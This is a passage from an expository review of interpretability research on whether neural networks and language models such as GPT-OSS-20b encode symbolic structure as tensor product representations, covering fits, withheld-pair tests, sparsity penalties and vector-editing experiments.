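The 2026 experiments began with ten recurrent networks trained to reverse lists. With bidirectional roles, the lowest approximation accuracy among the ten was 99.98%, or one wrong list out of 5,000. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, but left-to-right roles did poorly, which shows that the method can fail even with a sensible role scheme and thousands of adjustable numbers.

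McCoy and colleagues then trained four kinds of network to copy, reverse and interleave lists. These were recurrent networks, Transformers, Transformers whose decoder sees only one vector, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process all the letters at once. They trained ten networks for each of the 12 combinations of network type and task, and fitted an analysis model to each network under each of five role schemes, making 600 analysis models in total. The average accuracy with bidirectional roles was 0.973 for the one-vector Transformers on reversal and above 0.99 for the other 11 combinations.

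The ordinary Transformers contribute less to this result than the other designs, because the analysis model treated each of their vectors as a single filler-role pair. The four designs did not include the two-way decoders on which the earlier method had failed.

On sorting, the bag of words fitted all four designs at least reasonably well. Bidirectional roles still did better for most of them, so the networks had kept some information about order that sorting does not require. McCoy and colleagues added an alphabetical scheme, in which *C* has the role "first" in the list Q M Z C. The best scheme for each design reached 0.98 for the perceptrons and the one-vector Transformers, 0.94 for the recurrent networks and 0.87 for the ordinary Transformers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks may follow a TPR only roughly, or may combine several kinds of role.

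### Full stops in language models

The tests on vectors that language models compute at a full stop used the separately trained decoders described in the section on choosing inputs. These decoders reproduced the simple sentences perfectly from vectors rebuilt with subject, verb and object roles. For lists of nouns, vectors rebuilt with bidirectional roles did about as well as the language models' own vectors. Roles that label each noun by the one before it did much worse, although they also determine the order of the list.

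The complex sentences allow a comparison between roles based on linear position and roles based on grammar. In the grammatical scheme, a word's role is the chain of grammatical links from the word to the main verb. For example, an adjective's role might be "modifier of the subject of the *after* clause". Bidirectional roles performed better than grammatical roles in all seven models.

Bidirectional roles also did best when McCoy and colleagues trained decoders to output a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The researchers conclude that the vector at the full stop mainly records the sequence of words, and that a decoder can learn to derive the grammar from that sequence.

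This may be consistent with the structural probes that found parse trees in BERT, because those probes used the vectors of individual words, which may contain grammatical information that the full stop's vector lacks. A probe can also succeed by using only a small part of the space, whereas a rebuilt vector has to reproduce whatever the decoder uses.

### Replacing the input vectors of GPT-OSS-20b

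To test a language model's own behaviour instead of a separate decoder's, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20b six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, with four possible conclusions to choose from
- predicting the output of a short Python program
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a past-tense sentence to the present tense
- turning a statement into a question

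They kept the original vectors for the fixed instructions and replaced every later vector in the prompt, at all 25 layers, with a rebuilt one. GPT-OSS-20b then generated its answer using the rebuilt vectors.

Each token now had a vector, so the researchers also had to decide which words each vector contained. For the token *helped* in "The spy helped the poet", the five hypotheses were:

| Scheme | Assumed contents of the vector for *helped* |
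|---|---|
| Bag of words | *The*, *spy* and *helped*, without positions |
| Bidirectional, own word only | *helped*, with two words before it and none after |
| Bidirectional, all words so far | *The*, *spy* and *helped*, each with its position in the sentence so far |
| Task-specific, own word only | *helped* as the verb |
| Task-specific, all words so far | *The*, *spy* and *helped*, each with its grammatical role and the fact that the current token is the verb |

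The last scheme did best on all six tasks. Its average accuracy was always within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS-20b's own, and the gap was largest in arithmetic. Bidirectional roles for all the words so far came close on the three language tasks.

This test is demanding because a TPR can represent so little. The rebuilt vector for a token is a sum with one contribution from each word so far, so it cannot contain the product of two variable numbers. If GPT-OSS-20b had computed 6 × 3 and stored the result in the vectors for the prompt, the replacement would have erased it. Accuracy hardly fell, so the model can evidently do the multiplication while it writes the answer. It may also store some products earlier in normal use, which could explain why arithmetic had the largest gap.

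The analyst's own parser, however, supplied much of the analysis. In the arithmetic scheme, a digit's role includes whether it is negative and which operators precede it. In the programming scheme, a letter's role might be "second element of the list y, which is defined first". The result shows that GPT-OSS-20b can work from vectors that contain such an analysis, but not that the model's own vectors contain all of it at every layer. McCoy and colleagues used the same roles for every layer and acknowledge that different layers may encode different parts of this information.

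They also scored the answers as right or wrong, without checking whether GPT-OSS-20b gave the same answer as before. This makes little difference on tasks where the model is nearly perfect, but on syllogisms it was right only 76% of the time. Two sets of answers that are each 76% correct could both be right on as few as 52% of the problems. Measuring agreement with the model's original answers, as the sentence-encoder study did, would be a stricter test.

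### When rebuilt vectors work better than the originals

The decoders often reproduced complex sentences better from the rebuilt vectors than from the original vectors they were trained on. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, a decoder reproduced 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors and 96% from vectors rebuilt with bidirectional roles. The earlier study also found a few approximations that outperformed the originals, but it used new classifiers trained on the approximations, whereas these decoders were trained only on the original vectors.

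The difference is smaller when accuracy is measured per word. If errors were independent and every sentence had 12 words, 71% accuracy on whole sentences would correspond to 97.2% accuracy on words, and 96% would correspond to 99.7%.

McCoy and colleagues think that the language model's vectors follow a bidirectional TPR imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on that structure and makes mistakes when noise obscures it. The rebuilt vectors have the same structure without the noise. For example, suppose one coordinate is 1 for *A* and −1 for *C*, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.8. A decoder that uses the sign is right 71% of the time. Fitting the TPR to many lists averages out the noise, so the rebuilt coordinate is almost exactly 1 or −1 and the decoder is right every time.

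But the analyst gives the formula every word and its position, while the language model's vector, the decoder's other source, may have lost some of them. Suppose a network stores ten-word sentences as a perfect TPR but drops one random word from 29% of them. A decoder that reads these vectors and cannot guess the missing word gets 71% of sentences right. Each word is missing from only about 3% of the vectors, so the fitted formula gives it about 97% of its usual strength in every sentence. The decoder does better with the formula's output because it can read all the words, including those that the network lost and the analyst supplied.

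McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a successful approximation shows that the formula captures the information in the target that matters for the output, but that the formula may contain more information than the target does. They make this point about role schemes that are richer than necessary, but it applies equally when the formula includes words that a particular vector has lost.

Two further experiments could help distinguish these explanations. In the first, the analyst would use the best available probe to read the words and positions from the language model's vector, then rebuild the vector from those readings instead of from the true sentence. If the decoder still got 96% right, the original vector must have contained the information in a form the decoder could not fully use. If accuracy fell back to about 71%, that would suggest, though not prove, that the analyst had supplied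 the words.

The second experiment would add the residual from one sentence, which is its original vector minus the rebuilt one, to the rebuilt vector of another. If the residuals are noise unrelated to the words, accuracy should return to about 71%. If they mostly record missing words, accuracy should stay above that level, because subtracting *magician* from a sentence that has *sailor* in that position should usually leave *sailor* readable.

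Whichever explanation is right, the 96% result is evidence about the average structure of the vectors. The decoder was trained only on the language model's vectors but also worked on vectors made only by summing word-position pairs, so it would be surprising if the original vectors had no such component. The result is much weaker evidence about what the rest of each vector contains.

### Three positions on symbols

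McCoy and colleagues relate their results to three views about neural networks and symbols:

| Position | Claim |
|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Theories of the mind can do without symbols, which describe what networks do only roughly and often misleadingly |
| Implementationalism | A network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one |
| Limitivism | Networks approach symbol systems in the limit but in practice realise them only approximately |

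They reject eliminativism because networks without built-in symbols developed symbolic structure. They reject implementationalism because the match is close but imperfect. They regard the rise from 71% to 96% as their most direct evidence for limitivism, a view that Smolensky proposed in 1988.

The evidence counts against a strong form of eliminativism, which holds that symbolic descriptions are of little use for predicting what these networks do. Milder eliminativists already expect symbols to be a good approximation, especially on these tasks, each of which a short program could solve perfectly. McCoy and colleagues note that most natural language tasks are only partly systematic, and that they have not studied such tasks.

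Implementationalists can reply that engineers describe a computer chip as implementing logic even though its voltages vary a little. If the residuals in a network's vectors are only noise or forgotten words, the network could likewise be an unreliable implementation of a symbol system. The case for limitivism would be stronger if the residuals did something useful. McCoy and colleagues think they might, for example by letting a network combine strict rules with statistical knowledge about words, but the approximation results do not test this.

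Those results also do not show that networks approach a limit. McCoy and colleagues leave open which limit is relevant, and their candidates include unlimited training, unlimited network size and vanishing noise. An analyst could test the first two by fitting the same role scheme to later stages of training or larger models and checking whether the gap between original and rebuilt vectors shrinks.

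## Telling apart symbolic models that fit equally well

A linearly transformed TPR can rebuild a network's activations almost perfectly even if the network has no rule for combining fillers with roles. McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two small networks whose codes they had designed. One encoded a list of letters as a TPR. The other used an atomic pair code, which gives every letter-role pair its own random vector, and summed the vectors for the pairs in the list. The researchers left both encoders at their random starting values because training might have arranged the pair vectors systematically. They trained a Transformer to copy the list from each code, and all ten runs of both designs copied more than 99% of lists correctly.

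They then fitted TPRs to both codes with the procedure from the previous section. Both fits were good as long as the fitting data included every pair in the test lists. High approximation accuracy is therefore evidence that a code is a sum of filler-role pairs, but not that the pairs have anything in common.

### How W becomes a lookup table

As described earlier, W can store a separate vector for every filler-role pair when each filler and each role is a one-hot vector. This also holds whenever the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too, because their tensor products are then linearly independent.

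For the lists of nouns in language models, McCoy and colleagues used vectors long enough that W could have stored all 3,600 filler-role pairs separately, with 300 numbers for each of 300 nouns (the fillers) and 100 numbers for each of 12 bidirectional roles. The letter analyses were slightly more constrained, with 20 numbers per vector for 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles. A table of those 546 pairs, with 64 numbers each, would hold 34,944 numbers, and the fitted formula has about 26,600 parameters. The formula is smaller, but not by enough to rule out something close to a lookup table.

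### Withholding pairs

An analyst can tell such models apart by leaving some pairs out of the fit and testing whether the fitted formula predicts them. Suppose the network in the toy data set also handles the letter B, and the analyst fits a TPR to AA, AC, CA, CC, AB and CB, none of which has B in first position. AB is at (5, 1), halfway between AA at (4, 0) and AC at (6, 2). If each letter's vector is a single number, B must therefore lie halfway between A and C. The formula then predicts that BA is at (6, 0), halfway between AA and CA, which is correct. A network with an atomic pair code could put AB at (5, 1) but BA at (3, 7), and the prediction would fail.

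Now suppose the analyst gives each letter three numbers, a single 1 and two zeros. W then has a separate column for B in first position, which none of the six lists uses. Fitting leaves this column at its starting value, so the prediction for BA is arbitrary. The test can therefore fail because the analysis model is too large, even though the network's code is perfectly systematic.

In their letter experiments, McCoy and colleagues withheld A from first position, B from second, and so on up to F from sixth. They also withheld the same letters from the matching positions counted from the right, and tested only on six-letter lists, so that a withheld letter-position pair was new whichever end the network counted from. They withheld these pairs only from the analysis, and the target networks had trained on all of them.

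Withholding a pair takes more care with sentences, because the same pair may remain in the data under a different role scheme. Suppose the analyst withholds *doctor* as the subject but keeps "The doctor was helped by the spy", treating *doctor* as the object of the helping. If the network partly encodes word position, this sentence shows how it encodes *doctor* as the second word, which is also the subject's position in an active sentence. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested the binding with one fixed template, "The NOUN VERBED the NOUN, and the NOUN VERBED the NOUN", in which each grammatical role has its own word position. This template is unsuitable for choosing a role scheme, because that requires varied sentences.

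### The 1/n! baseline

Without systematic binding, a decoder could still get some lists right by elimination. For example, it might be tested on the list A M C K Q F after a fit that never included A in first position, C in third or F in sixth. The decoder can place M, K and Q, but even if it can also tell that the other letters are A, C and F, it has to guess where they go. Only one of the 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible arrangements is right. With *n* withheld letter-position pairs, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/*n*!.

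| Withheld pairs in the list | Accuracy expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.008 |

The baseline is deliberately generous because it assumes the missing letters are known and only their positions must be guessed. If the letters were unknown and the rebuilt vector gave no clue to them, guessing three would succeed once in 26³ = 17,576 attempts. Under this baseline, a list with only one withheld pair provides no evidence, because the missing letter has only one possible position.

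When McCoy and colleagues applied the test to their two designed codes, the TPR fitted to the systematic code generalised well, while the one fitted to the atomic pair code failed completely. For the trained letter networks, on lists with several withheld pairs, every combination of architecture and task averaged well above the baseline except the ordinary Transformer trained on interleaving. Some combinations varied a lot between runs. Results for full-stop vectors from all seven language models were also clearly above the baseline, except in some first layers. Results for GPT-OSS-20b were clearly above the baseline on five of the six tasks, but not on arithmetic.

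The baseline also changes the interpretation of a similar experiment by Enyan and McCoy, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They trained six recurrent networks to copy or reverse lists of six numbers drawn from a vocabulary of 20, then withheld one number from each position when fitting the TPRs. On lists with at least one withheld pair of number and position, the networks' decoders got 94% right on average. If the lists were otherwise random, about 88% of them contained exactly one withheld pair. Averaging 1/*n*! over all the lists, where *n* is the number of withheld pairs in a list, also gives a baseline of about 94%. The two networks of the simplest recurrent type scored 100%, but a GRU scored only 82% on copying.

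The reconstruction error in the same experiment is better evidence. The fits explained 95% of the variance on ordinary test lists and 93% on lists with withheld pairs. Because each list has six positions, a fit that substituted an average vector for a missing pair would have lost roughly a sixth of the variance. Enyan and McCoy also tested three models that turn sentences into vectors. When they withheld seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position, the variance explained fell only from 97% to 95%.

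### A penalty on unused dimensions

An analyst could prevent a lookup table by choosing short filler and role vectors, but vectors that are too short cannot capture the target network's code. McCoy and colleagues instead started with long vectors and added a penalty that encourages the fit to leave dimensions unused. They put the filler vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix F, so that each row holds one dimension's values for all the fillers. The L2,1 penalty is the sum of the lengths of the rows. With a similar matrix R for the roles, the fit minimises

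squared error + λ (L2,1 of F + L2,1 of R)

For example, two letters could have the vectors (3, 0) and (4, 0). The rows of F are (3, 4) and (0, 0), and the penalty is 5 + 0 = 5. If the letters have the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4), the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7. The squared entries add up to 25 in both cases, so a penalty on squared size would not distinguish the two codes. The L2,1 penalty is lower for the first code because it uses only one dimension.

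The researchers chose λ using some of the withheld pairs, such as those with B and E in the letter experiments, and kept the others for the final test. The figures below are validation results from the pairs used to choose λ, so they are probably somewhat optimistic.

| Vectors | Withheld pairs | Chance | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, copying | 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| GRU, interleaving | 2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
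| One-vector Transformer, interleaving | 2 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3, full stop | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1, full stop | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 2, full stop | 5 | 0.008 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, syllogisms | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20b, arithmetic | 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The full-stop inputs were probably lists of five nouns, although the paper's table labels them as sentences, because the template sentences have only four noun positions and the text describes choosing λ on lists.

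Validation and test results can differ. The ordinary Transformer trained on interleaving scored 1.00 on the validation pairs but was the exception among the letter networks in the final test.

### What it means that the result depends on the penalty

Without the penalty, an analyst would have concluded that the full-stop vectors of language models have no systematic binding. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of an atomic pair code, because a fit with too many dimensions can also fail the test.

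A successful fit is much harder to dismiss. The penalty contains no information about which vector a network uses for A in first position, so the fit can predict that vector only if it is related to the vectors for other pairs. The TPR fitted to the designed atomic pair code failed under the same procedure. The penalty is also not always necessary. Multi-layer perceptrons scored 1.00 on all three letter tasks without it, and Enyan and McCoy apparently obtained their results without it, although their filler and role vectors were long enough to allow a lookup table.

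The reason the penalty works is less clear, because it applies to F and R but not to W. Halving every filler and role vector and multiplying W by four leaves every rebuilt vector unchanged and halves the penalty. Repeating this rescaling can bring the penalty close to zero without removing any dimensions. The formula alone therefore doesn't single out the code with the fewest dimensions, and the benefit must depend partly on how training proceeds and when it stops. A penalty that also covered W would make the result easier to interpret.

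A more basic limit is that a network can fail the test even though its code is a TPR by definition. A network could compute tensor products from linearly independent letter vectors and linearly independent position vectors, then pass them through a random W. Its pair vectors would be unrelated, so it would fail. For such a network, "TPR" and "atomic pair code" describe the same vectors. The test detects whether the pair vectors are related closely enough for some of them to predict the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about *Mary-subject* and *Mary-object* concerned the same kind of relation.

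This limit may explain the poor result for arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues withheld 1, 2 and 3 from first position, leaving only seven digits for learning how that position affects a digit's vector. If the digits' vectors are nearly independent, seven of them provide little information about the other three. By contrast, a position in the noun lists still had 280 nouns. The chance level for arithmetic should also be higher than 1/*n*!, because 3 × 6 equals 6 × 3 and a decoder that swaps the two digits still gets the right answer, so the score of 0.43 is further below chance than it looks. This result doesn't settle whether GPT-OSS-20b binds digits to positions systematically.

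### Rich role schemes and large ones

Even when a network binds fillers to roles systematically, it can be unclear which roles it uses. Bidirectional roles can imitate left-to-right ones, so a good fit with bidirectional roles does not show that the network encodes the distance to the end of the list. McCoy and colleagues suggest simplifying a successful model until any further cut reduces its accuracy, but they did not do this, because they wanted to know whether any TPR fits rather than which one.

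An analyst who needs the simplest scheme can start with the smaller one and check how much the larger one improves the fit on new inputs. The analyst can also withhold some pairs, such as Z in third position of six-letter lists, while keeping Z in third position of shorter lists. If a left-to-right fit predicts the withheld vectors accurately, the network's code for that position does not depend on the length of the list.

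Larger schemes also have more parameters, so a better score might reflect flexibility rather than a better description. McCoy and colleagues compared the number of roles in winning and losing schemes:

| Inputs | Better scheme | Worse scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Letter lists | Bidirectional, 21 | Wickelroles, 729 |
| Noun lists, full stop | Bidirectional, 12 | Preceding noun, 301 |
| Syllogisms | Task-specific, 1,772 | Bidirectional, 1,956 |
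| Arithmetic | Task-specific, 185 | Bidirectional, 94 |
| Code | Task-specific, 3,771 | Bidirectional, 1,329 |
| Passives and changes of tense | Task-specific, 1,130 | Bidirectional, 993 |
| Questions | Task-specific, 1,283 | Bidirectional, 1,038 |

The first three rows show that having many roles is not enough for a good fit. In the code task, the task-specific scheme that assigns each vector only its own word has 99 roles, but it did slightly better than the bidirectional scheme for all the words so far, which has 1,329. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles also differ widely in accuracy, although both schemes have six roles for letter lists.

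But a large scheme also has a disadvantage, because each of its roles occurs less often in the fitting data. The scheme with 21 roles fit better than the one with 729, but this does not prove that extra roles give no advantage when there are enough examples of each. This doubt is greatest for the three language tasks, where the task-specific scheme has more roles and fits only slightly better. For passives and changes of tense, McCoy and colleagues rely on interventions to support the grammatical roles. An analyst could also adapt Hewitt and Liang's idea of a control task by splitting each bidirectional role at random until there are as many roles as in the grammatical scheme, then testing whether the extra roles alone improve the fit.

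### Binding rules that no linear fit can separate

A good fit also does not determine the binding rule. McCoy and colleagues do not see this as a problem for their argument, which concerns only what these codes have in common, and they leave narrowing down the choice of rule to future work.

A comparison that ignores invertible linear maps cannot distinguish some of the rules. For vectors of length 2, for example, circular convolution becomes entry-by-entry multiplication when every vector is replaced by the sum and difference of its two numbers. Let the filler be (1, 2) and the role (3, 1). Their circular convolution is (5, 7), whose sum and difference are (12, −2). The filler's sum and difference are (3, −1) and the role's are (4, 2), and multiplying these entry by entry also gives (12, −2).

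The same is true of longer vectors, except that the map is a Fourier transform and some of the numbers are complex. The next layer's weights can undo such a map, so the question of which of the two rules a network uses may have no answer unless the analyst has a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. An analyst can, however, detect codes that take a majority vote or rescale the sum, because they violate the additive constraint.

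### Independent features, bound pairs and retrieval

Many researchers describe activations without using roles. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers then try to match each direction to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. If the dictionary has separate directions for *doctor-subject* and *doctor-object*, as in an atomic pair code, it can represent word order, but the method doesn't require the two directions to be related.

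Enyan and McCoy argue that systematic binding could explain why such methods work. They fitted one TPR to each model's vectors and used it to construct the tools that researchers normally train or compute separately. The linear probes came from the unbinding procedure described earlier. For analogies between lists, such as

E(2 1 7) − E(3 1 0) + E(3 5 0) ≈ E(2 5 7)

they computed the step from 1 to 5 in second position directly from the fitted filler and role vectors. The constructed analogies were at least as accurate as those that used the networks' own vectors.

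They also built sparse autoencoders for sentences like "the actor will see the chef", with one feature for each of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. These reconstructed an average of 96% of the variance, slightly less than trained autoencoders did. This figure overstates how much the symbolic description explains, because the autoencoder calculates 159 continuous values from the activation vector itself, and those values can carry information that the three words do not determine. For Qwen3-8B, the autoencoder explained 99% of the variance, whereas the TPR, given only the subject, verb and object, explained 71%.

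These results unify the methods, but they don't favour binding over independent features. As noted earlier, an atomic pair code also satisfies the analogy equation. Linear probes can read out its pairs just as easily if the pair vectors are linearly independent, and a sparse autoencoder with one feature per pair matches the code exactly.

An analyst with a trained autoencoder could look for binding in its features. If binding is systematic and the filler vectors are short, one linear map should convert the differences between subject features, such as *doctor-subject* minus *nurse-subject*, into the corresponding differences between object features. The analyst would fit this map on some nouns and test it on others. This applies the withheld-pair test to features that the autoencoder learned without being given the role scheme.

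Another line of research studies how a language model retrieves the right item when the prompt contains several pairs. A prompt might state that a coin is in the jar, a ring is in the cup and a stamp is in the box, then ask what is in the cup. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) finds evidence of three mechanisms. The positional mechanism identifies the cup as part of the second pair and retrieves the object from that pair. The lexical mechanism uses the word *cup* to find the object paired with it, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer directly to *ring*.

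Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that the positional mechanism works well for retrieving items near the beginning or end of the context but becomes unreliable in the middle, where the other two mechanisms provide a sharper signal. They tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Earlier work had attributed such retrieval to position alone.

| Account | Claim | Evidence against it |
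|---|---|---|
| Independent features | Each pair has its own unrelated direction | The fit predicts withheld pairs |
| Systematic binding | A rule computes the vector for each pair from its filler and role | Withheld pairs stay unpredictable even when the fit has few dimensions and many examples |
| Several retrieval mechanisms | The model uses position, partner words and direct pointers together | One mechanism predicts the model's answers equally well throughout the context |

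The accounts overlap. McCoy and colleagues accept that a network may encode atomic concepts alongside bound pairs, and retrieval mechanisms concern how a model uses its vectors rather than how it builds them. But the mixture of mechanisms is a reason not to settle on a single role scheme. In the lexical mechanism, the partner word serves as a role, much like the preceding noun in the noun lists. The TPR analyses of full stops used lists of at most five nouns, which have few middle positions. Bidirectional roles might fit less well on prompts with dozens of pairs, where retrieval by position alone is unreliable.

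### Systematic vectors without systematic behaviour

Evidence of binding seems to conflict with a long record of networks failing on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite experiments by Kim and Linzen, who trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. When the training sentences contained *hedgehog* only as a subject, the networks often made mistakes with *hedgehog* as an object. We might expect a network that computed every pair's vector by the same rule to get these sentences right.

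The two findings are compatible if training makes the vectors systematic only for combinations that occur in the training data. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an older method that learns a table with one vector for each word. Its vectors reportedly satisfy *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen*. Later researchers questioned such results, but they serve here only as an example. Nothing in word2vec's design relates one vector in the table to another, so the relation can only come from training. If the training text never contained *queen*, there would be no reason to expect its vector to satisfy the equation.

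A network for two-letter lists could behave the same way. If its training data never had B in first position, its vectors for the other pairs could follow the toy code exactly while its vector for BA was unrelated to the code. The withheld-pair test would not reveal this, because the pairs it withholds were in the network's training data.

An analyst could investigate by leaving some pairs out of the network's training, fitting a TPR to the remaining pairs, and using it to compute vectors for the missing ones. The analyst would then give these vectors to the decoder. If the decoder answers correctly from them but not from the encoder's own vectors, the encoder has failed to generalise. If the decoder also fails with the computed vectors, either it cannot handle the missing pairs or the fitted TPR does not extend to them.

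## Testing whether the network uses the structure

A symbolic code can match a network's activations even if the later layers don't use it or rely on another copy of the same information. To test whether the network uses the code, the analyst changes the activations according to the symbolic model and checks whether the output changes as that model predicts.

Feeding rebuilt vectors to a network shows that the symbolic parts together are enough to produce the right output. Soulos and colleagues point out that the test does not establish whether changing each part on its own has the right effect.

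*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) found that image models could pass several tests of symbolic structure but fail a causal one. Each image belonged to one of 18 classes, and each class combined a layout, a shape and a type of outline. Linear probes could find these component concepts in the models' vectors, and removing one concept left the others readable. Removing a concept should also have reduced classification to chance wherever the class depended on that concept, but it did not. The removal method may be at fault, because the reported results come from deleting a single direction, and a second copy of the concept could have survived. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the models might pass the causal test with better tools.

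### Editing one part of a vector

Replacing a part is more precise than deleting it, and a linearly transformed TPR says exactly what to replace. Each filler-role pair contributes its own vector, W(f ⊗ r), to the sum. In the toy data, these are the contributions:

| Letter | In first position | In second position |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| C | (6, 0) | (3, 3) |

The activation vector for CA is (8, 0). To change the first letter to A, the analyst subtracts the part for C in first position and adds the part for A:

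(8, 0) − (6, 0) + (2, 0) = (4, 0)

This is the vector for AA. The shift b needs no attention, since it occurs once in every list.

The same arithmetic can change roles. Turning CA into AC means moving both letters:

(8, 0) − (6, 0) − (1, 1) + (2, 0) + (3, 3) = (6, 2)

An edit also preserves whatever the symbolic model leaves out. If the network has a third unit that is 100 for capitals, the edit turns (8, 0, 100) into (4, 0, 100), and the list stays in capitals. A vector rebuilt from letters and positions alone would lose the capitalization.

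### Constituent surgery

Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit and called it "constituent surgery". They applied it to their recurrent network for SCAN, the task of translating commands into actions, using the roles their role learner had discovered. For example, they took the network's vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the part for *opposite* and added the part for *around*. The decoder should then output alternating left turns and jumps instead of two left turns and a jump.

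They exchanged only words that the SCAN grammar treats as interchangeable. If the new word would change the roles of other words under their rules for assigning roles, they updated the parts for those words too. They did not replace *and* or *after* because changing either affects many roles at once.

Edits can also follow one another. One chain began with "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice" and replaced *run* with *look*, *jump* with *walk*, *left* with *right*, *twice* with *thrice* and *opposite* with *around*. The decoder produced the correct actions after every step. Soulos and colleagues report high accuracy overall for chains of up to five edits. Long chains are a harder test than single edits because each edit starts from the result of the last, so errors in the parts would accumulate.

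McCoy and colleagues repeated the method on their letter networks, with 1,000 edits for each. Accuracy was close to perfect for the perceptrons, the recurrent networks and the one-vector Transformers. The researchers left out the ordinary Transformers because each of their vectors seems to hold a single letter, so an edit would overwrite the entire vector.

They also edited the full-stop vectors of the seven language models, replacing one noun in a list of five or in a two-clause sentence. Accuracy was close to that on unedited vectors. But as before, a separately trained decoder produced the output, so the result gives little evidence about whether the language models themselves use the parts.

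### Edits inside GPT-OSS-20b

In the next experiments, GPT-OSS-20b produced its own answers on the same six tasks as in the experiments that replaced its input vectors. Editing takes more work here because, under the best-fitting role scheme, every token's vector also describes the words before it. Changing *spy* to *astronaut* in "The spy helped the poet." therefore means editing the vectors for *spy*, *helped*, *the*, *poet* and the full stop. The analyst subtracts a different part from each vector because the role combines the position of *spy* with that of the current token. Across 25 layers, changing one word requires editing at least 125 vectors.

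McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. The table lists the kinds they describe individually.

| What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A digit in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| An element of a list in Python code | 0.99 |
| The number of repetitions in the code | 1.00 |
| Which function the code calls | 0.95 |
| Which variable the function receives | 0.96 |
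| The positions of two numbers, which trade places | 0.978 |
| The list that a letter belongs to | 0.950 |
| An adjective, moved from object to subject | 0.980 |
| A prepositional phrase, moved from object to subject | 0.892 |
| A relative clause, moved from object to subject | 0.958 |

In the first row, for instance, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The first five rows change fillers and the other five change roles. These examples average 0.96, so they are among the more successful of the 31.

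The task was to put a past-tense sentence into the present, and English past-tense verbs do not show whether their subject is singular or plural. When an edit moves a relative clause to a different noun, the clause's verb may have to change from *recommends* to *recommend*. GPT-OSS-20b usually made this change. The original wording did not supply the new verb form, so the model must have computed the agreement from the edited structure.

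The positional information in GPT-OSS-20b's activation vectors must have arisen through training, so the role edits are not just adjusting position vectors that engineers built into the model. The original Transformer design added such vectors to its input, whereas GPT-OSS-20b handles position by modifying the calculation that determines how strongly tokens attend to one another.

McCoy and colleagues take the gap between 0.903 and 1 as a sign that the model does not treat these parts exactly as a symbol system would. Some failures may instead be ordinary mistakes, since GPT-OSS-20b gets some problems, especially syllogisms, wrong without any editing. This explanation would not apply if the test covered only problems that the model gets right. Errors in the fitted parts would also lower the score.

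These edits do not test for systematic binding, because they would work just as well on an atomic pair code. For example, GPT-OSS-20b's arithmetic vectors failed the withheld-pair test, yet edits to digits succeeded 97.8% of the time. An analyst could combine the two tests by editing in a pair that was absent from the fit and checking whether the predicted part has the right effect on the model's behaviour.

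### How far an edit has to reach

McCoy and colleagues also ran the edits on the target token's vector alone. Changing the filler still worked almost as well, but changing the role became much less accurate. They conclude that GPT-OSS-20b keeps a word's identity mainly at the word's own token but spreads structural information over many tokens.

This qualifies the earlier result that the best approximation came from a scheme in which each vector describes all the words so far. The local edits suggest that what later vectors record about the identities of earlier words matters little on these tasks.

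### Grammar or word order

Bidirectional roles, which record only word order, had approximated GPT-OSS-20b almost as well as grammatical roles on the language tasks. The successful edits might therefore work by moving words to new linear positions. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of changes such as these:

1. "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
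2. "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both move *popular* from fifth to eighth place, but grammatically the first moves it from a phrase inside the subject to the object, and the second moves it from the object to a phrase inside the object. If only linear position matters, the edit computed for one sentence should work on the other.

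Edits applied to the right sentence succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. The table gives the success rates when the researchers swapped the edits. Each cell contains two mismatched combinations.

| Construction and direction of the move | Passive task | Present-tense task |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase, adjective moves later | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Prepositional phrase, adjective moves earlier | 0.03 and 0.00 | 0.03 and 0.07 |
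| Relative clause, adjective moves later | 0.00 and 0.03 | 0.04 and 0.38 |
| Relative clause, adjective moves earlier | 0.53 and 0.07 | 0.39 and 0.61 |

In 12 of the 16 cases, an edit that matched the word order but not the grammar almost never worked. In the other four, all with relative clauses, such edits worked 38% to 61% of the time. Word order alone cannot explain the results, since it predicts no difference between matched and exchanged edits. A purely grammatical explanation does not easily account for the four exceptions. The vectors may contain both kinds of information, and the model may rely on grammar more in some constructions than in others.

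### Causal abstraction

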